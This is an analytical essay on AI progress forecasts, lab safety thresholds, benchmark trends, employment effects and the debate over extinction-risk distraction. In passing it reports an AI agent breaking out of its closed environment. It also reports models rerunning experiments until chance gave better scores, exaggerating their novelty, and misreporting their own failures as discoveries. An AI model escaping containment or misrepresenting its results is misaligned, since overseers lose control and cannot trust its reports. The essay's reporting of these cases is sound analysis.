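Anthropic had decided in advance what pace of progress would call for extra precautions, much as Ball had named the ability that would change his mind about regulation. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the threshold in the company's safety policy can be reached in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two did before. The doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

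The second route applies if the company either observes the doubling or expects it. On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier it had said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when.

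In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than double. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that figures in the private version of the report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

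This dispute shows a problem with waiting for agreed evidence before acting. Benchmarks measure finished models, so by the time scores show an acceleration, the research behind it is already over. On 2 November Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. If a company can recognize an acceleration late despite having the data, a government office that has to ask for the data probably will too. Including expectations in the threshold reduces the delay but makes the decision depend on forecasts that outsiders cannot examine.

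Meeting the threshold has fairly modest consequences. According to Zinner, Anthropic plans to record critical work on AI development, use AI to look for threats from staff and AI systems, and test its models more systematically. Its policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic will not commit to following them alone. In June, it took the same position on a pause, which Fortune (2026) reported it would support only if several well-funded laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions.

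Anthropic also has an interest in appearing close to something enormous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as making self-improving AI the core of its business plan. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing". METR's work is a partial check on this incentive, because METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though it depends on the company for access.

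### Altman and Brockman's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026 chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* in response to the prospect of superintelligence. They proposed that laboratories across the industry agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. They did not propose a general halt, since they also considered it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

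OpenAI says that caution has already hurt it competitively. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that in September the company paused training and testing of its strongest models because an AI agent had broken out of its closed environment. Altman and Brockman argue that without shared rules, a careful laboratory falls behind.

Any such limit needs a measure. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. It is convenient because laboratories can calculate it for any language model, but it is an odd way to compare AI with people. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris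 et al., 2022) found that even small models of the time predicted the next piece of text better than people did, though nobody thought those models were superintelligent.

The proposal is also incomplete. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman suggest basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they do not say where it should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that did not comply. In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That may be too harsh for a first draft, but a government could not enforce the proposal as it stands.

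### Evidence for a slower transition

METR studied what people can do with AI's help, but tests of AI working alone show less dramatic results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each tried to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published, which teaches a model using its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the published method or had internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of specialised chip time to come up with ideas, write the code and run experiments.

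GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. After Epoch adjusted for the slowdown and excluded gains that did not count, 15 percent remained, and that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both exaggerated the novelty of their work. A researcher using them would have to check everything, which would cancel some of the time saved.

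Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training did better but still could not match it, so they had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one. But the comparison is demanding, because Epoch chose a human idea that had already succeeded, and most human ideas do not. Owen and Bye also found that recent models did far better than models would have a year earlier.

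*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), another Epoch study, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

These results are compatible with METR's. An assistant that cannot run a research project can still write the code, start the experiments and find the errors for someone who can. But if people must still choose the problems and check the results, their time will eventually limit the pace of research. Superintelligence within a year would probably require AI to take over that work too. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though some researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

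Even with these limits, a government may reasonably prepare for something that has a 10 percent chance of happening within a few years. But the limits are a reason not to let one early date determine all of AI policy. For example, cutting back a retraining programme because superintelligence is expected to make it irrelevant soon would be a serious mistake if AI research turned out to need people for much longer.

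### When both conversations are about the same year

If the faster forecasts are right, people can no longer separate the two conversations by date. Transformative AI may arrive earlier than Ball's guess of 2029 to 2035. Engineers at Anthropic already use Claude to help build its successors. Their use of it raises the near-term question of how many programmers employers will need and, at the same time, the transformative AI question of whether people can still understand and control the development of the next model.

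Near-term and transformative changes still differ in size and kind. A fall in demand for programmers could be painful, but governments have dealt with the decline of other occupations and have data on what helped. Loss of control over AI development could be irreversible, and the evidence about it is largely forecasts and redacted reports. Officials can consider both questions together and still require different evidence and remedies for each.

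Keeping the two conversations apart also prevents bad inferences. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast does not show that hospitals will adopt AI twice as fast.

The case for building policy around transformative AI is therefore much stronger for some policies than for others. It is strong for rules about what leading laboratories must disclose about their internal models, how they guard them and when they must stop, because these rules affect the feedback directly and may come too late if governments wait. It is weak for hospital software or unemployment benefits, where officials mainly need to know what current systems do and how quickly people are adopting them. Visas for AI researchers are harder to classify, since they affect both ordinary economic growth and the speed of frontier research.

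## Whether the present is overrated and the future underrated

Supporters of separation say that mixing the two conversations leads people to overrate present AI and underrate what comes later. Amara's law predicts the same two mistakes about any technology. But the law is a saying that nobody seems to have tested as a general rule, so the claim about AI needs its own evidence.

### The origin of Amara's law

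Roy Amara was a systems engineer who ran the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates his law to 1978. Ridley's *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* gives a less certain date, because Amara's colleagues remember him saying it sometime in the 1960s or 1970s.

The idea was already familiar by then. In 1965 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider repeated what he called a "modern maxim", that people expect too much of one year and too little of five or ten. The quotation website WIST (2023) records a version that Bill Gates published in 1996, which compares two years with ten.

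Amara gave no number of years, so supporters of his law can decide afterwards which years count as the short run. A proper test would fix the periods in advance, collect forecasts made at the time and compare them with some measure of what happened. It would also have to include technologies that failed. People usually apply the law to successes such as the internet, but those who expected supersonic passenger flight to become common overestimated it in the long run too.

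Early forecasts about AI don't fit the law well either. Open Philanthropy has collected several from the 1950s. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. In 1959 I. J. Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which meant between about 1972 and 1989. The later date was thirty years away, which is a long run, and Good still overestimated how far AI would get by then.

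Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for the law. People excited about a new technology forget the mundane reasons why it changes little at first, and they also forget that its consequences compound.

### How one forecaster can make both mistakes

Suppose that someone measures a technology's effect in points, and a forecaster expects it to grow by 10 points a year. The actual effect after *t* years is

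5 × (2^(t/2) − 1)

so that every two years add twice as many points as the two years before.

| Year | Expected effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 |
| 4 | 40 | 15 |
| 8 | 80 | 75 |
| 10 | 100 | 155 |
| 12 | 120 | 315 |

The forecaster overestimates the effect until just after year eight and underestimates it from then on. The overestimate is largest around year five, when the forecast is 50 points and the actual effect is about 23. A journalist who checked the forecast that year would reasonably call it hype. By year 12, the forecast is less than half the actual effect.

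This forecaster made both errors by drawing a straight line through a process that compounds, without confusing a chatbot with a superintelligence. So even if people do overrate present AI and underrate future AI, that does not prove that mixing the two conversations is the cause.

The dates also depend heavily on the rate of growth. If the amount added doubles every year instead of every two years, the actual effect is 15 points after two years and 35 after three, compared with forecasts of 20 and 30. The crossing therefore moves to between years two and three. Lawmakers drafting a bill in year two would see a technology that had disappointed people. If the law took effect in year four, the technology would have almost twice the forecast effect (75 points against 40).

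Growth may also stop. If the effect in the table levelled off at 35 points in year six, the forecaster would always be too optimistic. The forecaster underestimates the long run only if the effect keeps compounding, and early disappointment does not guarantee that it will.

### Thirteen months of benchmark scores

"Effect" can mean what AI is able to do, or what changes when people use it. AI's abilities have grown extremely fast.

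| Measure | Earlier result | Recent result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index: freelance projects that AI completes acceptably | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% (November 2026) |
| METR's time horizon | About an hour (March 2025) | Up to 27 hours (November 2026) |
| Problems resolved among the 100 most-discussed open ones in mathematics | No more than 4 in any one year | 32 in six months of 2026 |

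*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of these to ordinary paid work. It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, including architectural drawings, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human graders compared each AI's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects.

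According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent by July. A second agent inspected its work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, three times as much as its rivals. The score therefore reflects the second agent and the larger budget as well as a better model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

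ARC-AGI-3 tests systems on unfamiliar interactive puzzles. People could solve all of them when the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March 2026. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard set-up, and Mowshowitz reported a higher score of 79 percent for Fable 5.2.

To calculate a time horizon, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then estimates how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer for people. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model can work alone. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the best model's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that it had been doubling roughly every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment,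 Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. People and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal models.

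### How much the scores mean

None of these figures measures how much work AI could take over. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that even an eight-hour horizon would not allow AI to automate all jobs. METR's tasks suit a new employee or contractor who knows nothing about the organisation, whereas an experienced employee uses years of background knowledge. The tasks also come with clear instructions and a definite way to check the answer, while most jobs involve other people and vaguer standards.

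The length of a horizon is also less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

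METR has also had to keep replacing its tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original figures mostly took people eight hours or less, and by May METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The November estimate uses a new set with longer tasks.

A tenfold increase in an AI's time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The recent gains are more impressive than the early ones because they came where difficulty rises faster with task length.

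The most serious challenge comes from AI companies' own data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data released by OpenAI and Google on how AI performs on their internal work with horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from benchmark scores, using a stricter standard of 80 percent success. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's estimate of about 12 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated one.

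Naam answers several objections, including that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be far ahead. The ratios are also better evidence about the extrapolations than about METR's direct measurements. Still, a gap of more than a hundredfold is hard to explain away, and it involves the kind of work the faster forecasts depend on.

Work that requires judgement seems to account for much of the gap. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI companies can train a model on thousands of problems with checkable answers, but rewarding a good choice of research question is harder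 because it may take years to tell whether the choice was good.

Epoch's researchers had the same difficulty when they gave AI their own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models met 65 percent of the requirements an employee would have to meet, but every task would have gone back for revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then reported the failures as an important discovery about the models.

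Work that is 65 percent right may save an employer very little, because somebody has to find the other 35 percent. The saving jumps once the work is acceptable without checking. Epoch had to drop one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. For each task, steady progress in ability can therefore have almost no economic effect for years and then a large one.

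### Productivity, pay and jobs

So far AI's economic effect is small in most of the data. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 percent higher than a year before. That is close to the average since the late 1940s and at the low end of the range for the previous two years. The economy as a whole grew faster, at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, partly because companies were building data centres, which adds to output straight away whether or not anyone later uses them profitably.

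Workers' share of gross domestic income fell to a record low of 49.6 percent in the third quarter, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929. AI cannot be the whole explanation, because the share was already well below its 1970 level before people used chatbots. Replacing people with machines would be expected to lower the share, but the national figure does not show how much of the latest fall AI caused.

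Studies that follow particular workers are more informative. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed useful, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers before and after chatbots arrived, and also compared those whose employers encouraged chatbots with those whose employers did not. Users saved about 3 percent of their time on average. The effect on earnings and recorded hours was close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 1 percent.

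In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used monthly payroll records covering millions of American workers and found a much larger effect on young people. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed ones, while older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The comparison controls for shocks that hit a whole firm, but it does not fully rule out causes that particularly affected junior programmers, such as the end of the technology industry's hiring boom when interest rates rose.

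The two findings can both be true, because an employer can stop hiring juniors without changing the pay or hours of existing staff, who make up most of the workers in an average. The American result is also a reason to ask whether AI affects jobs before the national unemployment rate changes.

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives who personally used AI did so for only an hour or two a week. The surveyed executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years.

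All of these studies cover chatbots and early agents. They do not show how the models of late 2026 will affect employment, because employers have had those models for only a few weeks.

### METR's experiment with programmers

Few studies compare what people expected from AI with what it did for them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes one that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

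The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent. Economists expected a cut of 39 percent, and machine learning experts 38 percent. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterward they still believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

The result soon became a favourite argument against AI hype, but METR reported different results in February 2026. In a larger experiment that began in late 2025, programmers from the original group took 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. The experiment had also become hard to run, because 30 to 50 percent of the programmers said they had left out some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so METR thought the true gain was likely larger.

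The slowdown therefore applied to particular tools at a particular time, and someone who cited it in 2026 as a fact about AI in general was using an old measurement. The finding about perception has held up better. People who used AI every day misjudged its effect on the work they had just done by about 40 percentage points, which is a good reason to distrust surveys in which employees estimate the time they save.

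### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Sam Altman compared using it to talking to an expert with a doctorate. Many users found it only slightly better than what they had. Some missed the friendlier manner of an older model, so OpenAI brought it back within days.

Some commentators drew conclusions about the whole future of AI. Within a week, Cal Newport asked in the *New Yorker* whether AI might not get much better than this. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said that predictions of a rapid takeoff to superintelligence had been wrong, since the leading companies' models were performing at similar levels. Sacks conflated the two conversations by treating a product launch as the answer to a question about superintelligence.

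METR's measurements that month did not support complaints that progress had reached a plateau. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, listed GPT-5's time horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) calculated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the historical rate of about every 210 days.

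Greenblatt was also disappointed, but for a better reason. He had seen fairly good arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by that August, and horizons had fallen short. A commenter in the LessWrong thread compared GPT-5's 25-minute horizon at 80 percent success with the four hours that a curve from *AI 2027* showed for the end of the year. Both were checking a forecast that specified a quantity and a date. The result counted against a very fast path for 2025, but it was not evidence that AI would stay near GPT-5's level. Fifteen months later, the best public models had horizons about 12 times as long as GPT-5's on METR's newer set of tasks.

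The name GPT-5 was part of the trouble. A company chooses when to give a model a new number, and by August 2025 users had already had o3 and other intermediate models for months. They compared GPT-5 with the model they had used the day before, so they saw only the last small step in the progress since GPT-4.

### The fall in AI shares

Investors were disappointed in autumn 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American index, fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

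Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports that investors sold because they were worried about how companies would finance their spending, whether it would earn a return, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. Investors could have all these worries and still expect AI to keep improving. METR published its evidence of faster progress at Anthropic on the same day as the sell-off.

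A company's share price depends on the profits its owners can expect and on how much investors will pay for those profits today. AI could transform medicine while fierce competition kept model developers' profits low. The Nasdaq lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015, even though the internet became part of almost everyone's daily life over those fifteen years. Investors in 2000 were right that the internet would change the world, but they still paid too much for their shares.

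Prices have some effect on the future, because developers need money for chips and power. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. If prices fell and lenders lost confidence, companies would build fewer data centres and progress would probably slow, much as research funding shrank after the disappointments of the 1980s. The slowdown would be a result of the fall in prices, not evidence that investors had discovered a limit to the technology.

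### Who has overrated what

There is good evidence that people expect too much economic benefit from AI too soon. In METR's study, programmers, economists and machine learning experts all predicted that AI would save the programmers a lot of time, but it slowed them down. National productivity in 2026 has not risen nearly as much as benchmark scores have.

Many people have recently underestimated what AI can do, even over the next few months. METR's findings surprised even the *AI 2027* forecasters, who are among the most enthusiastic anywhere. Kokotajlo had given only a 50 percent chance that AI would surpass the best human researchers before 2029, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought the group's expectation forward to 2027. Sceptics had to revise their views more, especially about mathematics.

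There is also some evidence about forecasts over ten years, the long run in both Licklider's and Gates's versions of the saying. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council noted that people compared AI's promise with that of mobile computing. Officials who took that comparison as a guide to what AI could do in 2026 badly underestimated it. Simon and Good had overestimated AI over similar or longer periods, so the direction of the error depends at least as much on who is forecasting, and when, as on how far ahead they look.

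There is no record yet of AI's long-run effect on society. Growth of 2.1 percent in output per hour is consistent both with the early years of the curve in the table and with AI never mattering much to the economy. The question may stay open for a long time, as the new mathematics illustrates. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results OpenAI released in October, but has no doubt that some of the ideas would prove useful once people understood them.

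There is little evidence that the same people overrate present AI and underrate future AI. The executives in the international survey, who decide how most AI is used, expected a modest gain of 1.4 percent over three years. Sacks underrated later systems because a present one had disappointed people, but he did not overrate the present one. Salesmen and investors may overrate what AI will do for the economy soon, while sceptics underrate what it will be able to do later, and a listener who hears both groups may mistake them for a single confused public. If so, Toner's warning is more accurate about the debate as a whole than about most of its participants.

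## Whether talk of extreme risks draws attention from present harms

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosophical article *Big bang, low bar* replied to it. Like *Nature*, the British House of Lords said that fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, and it considered those fears exaggerated, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. O'Shaughnessy similarly worries about officials' limited time and money.

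People who call extinction talk a distraction may mean any of three things:

- Warnings about extinction make the public worry less about harms such as bias and job losses.
- The warnings change what journalists report and what officials discuss.
- The warnings redirect grants, staff and research.

Experiments can test whether talk of extreme risks changes what people worry about. Measuring its effect on the press and officials requires counting articles, meetings and laws, and measuring its effect on funding requires looking at grants. Such talk could draw money away from work on present harms without making the public less worried about them.

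Few critics have explained how the distraction is supposed to work. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an exception, argues that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. That is true, but the attention paid to extreme risks could come from sport or tax policy instead of from another problem with AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises the further difficulty that ChatGPT may have caused the hype, the investment and the talk of extinction, which all grew at the same time.

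### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public worry in three experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were all about catastrophe, another's about present harms, and the third's about benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in subject.

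Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various problems. Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first experiment that this question mixed up two things, so they added separate questions about how likely each problem was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed the average ratings. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

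| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
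| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, with no consistent sign that they reduced worry about present harms. In the first experiment, people became more worried about both. Whichever headlines they read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact.

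The fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment is the best evidence for distraction. It narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. But the third experiment included no Britons, so it cannot rule out that British readers reacted differently.

The design also made distraction hard to detect. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could give every risk a high rating, whereas an editor has to choose which stories go on the front page. They also read five headlines once, which is very different from reading about extinction every day for a year. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas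 can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

When the study appeared, Narayanan wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He said the worry had not come true for policy either, because AI safety and AI ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

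### Opinion after the September resignation

In September 2026, the public heard far more warnings about extreme AI risks than any experiment could deliver. On 9 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time important staff still at the company publicly agreed, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) described a surge of public attention in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, and that attention grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. By 20 September, 69 percent of Americans had followed the news about those calls, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026).

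Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that warnings about extinction have not displaced everyday worries about AI. It found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own.

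Two polls six months apart cannot isolate the effect of one month's news, but they agree with the experiments, as do most of the earlier polls. In Britain, YouGov asked people during the government's 2023 AI Safety Summit what AI made them think of first. *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that only 18 percent said human survival, while 50 percent said everyday matters such as jobs. These shares were nearly the same as in an earlier poll, even though newspapers that week were full of apocalyptic warnings. In the United States, YouGov found during 2025 that fear of extinction and strong concern about particular effects of AI had risen together, although fewer people expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry.

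Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest series. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, the year in which warnings about extinction became common. It has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. The warnings did not prevent the rise, though they may not have caused it either, because ChatGPT became popular in the same period.

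The share of American liberals concerned that AI might end humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

### What happened after the warnings of 2023

Spring 2023 was an earlier natural test. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful models, and in May leading researchers and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction. By the end of that year, there were five kinds of evidence on whether present harms had lost out:

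- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bills on subjects including workers' rights, deepfakes and interference in elections. The British summit leaned the other way, and three of its four discussions of risks concerned subjects related to existential risk.
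- **Searches.** Google users looked up algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright more often after the spring than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the warnings. They looked up autonomous weapons less often.
- **Followers.** Critics who concentrated on present harms, such as Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender, gained followers on Twitter faster than before, perhaps because journalists wanted someone to answer the warnings.
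- **Grants.** The Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years in 2021. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million for three years, almost four times as much per year. In November ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.
- **Environmentalism.** Rich countries began to care about climate change after they had started to control air pollution, and poor countries have not forgotten about air pollution since.

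A statistical analysis of the searches was meant to separate interest in extinction from interest in AI generally. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually vary), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and those for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. For most other topics, the effect was not distinguishable from zero. These estimates are reliable only if nothing except general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely.

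None of the five is strong evidence by itself. Foundations take months to decide on a grant, so they may have decided on some of the 2023 grants before the warnings. The summit is the clearest case of displacement, but its organisers made their choice because they thought existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

### Press, legislation and grants since then

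Newer studies of the press mostly find that journalists write about the present. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024 in six countries, including the United States, Britain and India. They used a language model to identify and categorise the harms in each article. Socioeconomic and environmental risks came up most often. Right-leaning American outlets gave most space to criminals and other malicious users. In another sample from 27 countries, existential risk ranked fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risk. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that three leading American newspapers emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures.

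Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites studies from 2023 that give a different impression. One study of British headlines from early that year found that many were sensational and tended towards warnings. The two findings could both be right, since headlines are usually more dramatic than articles and early 2023 was an unusual time.

Company announcements may draw more news coverage away from present harms than talk of extreme risks does. Researchers who examined British coverage of AI in 2018 found that nearly 60 percent of articles were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

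These studies of the press don't cover the months after September 2026, when officials paid more attention to extreme risks. SiliconANGLE reported that Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon's resignation by promising a bill to ban superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that the United States began a dialogue with China on AI in September and that the White House and six AI companies reached an accord in October. It is too early to say whether officials dropped anything to make room for this work.

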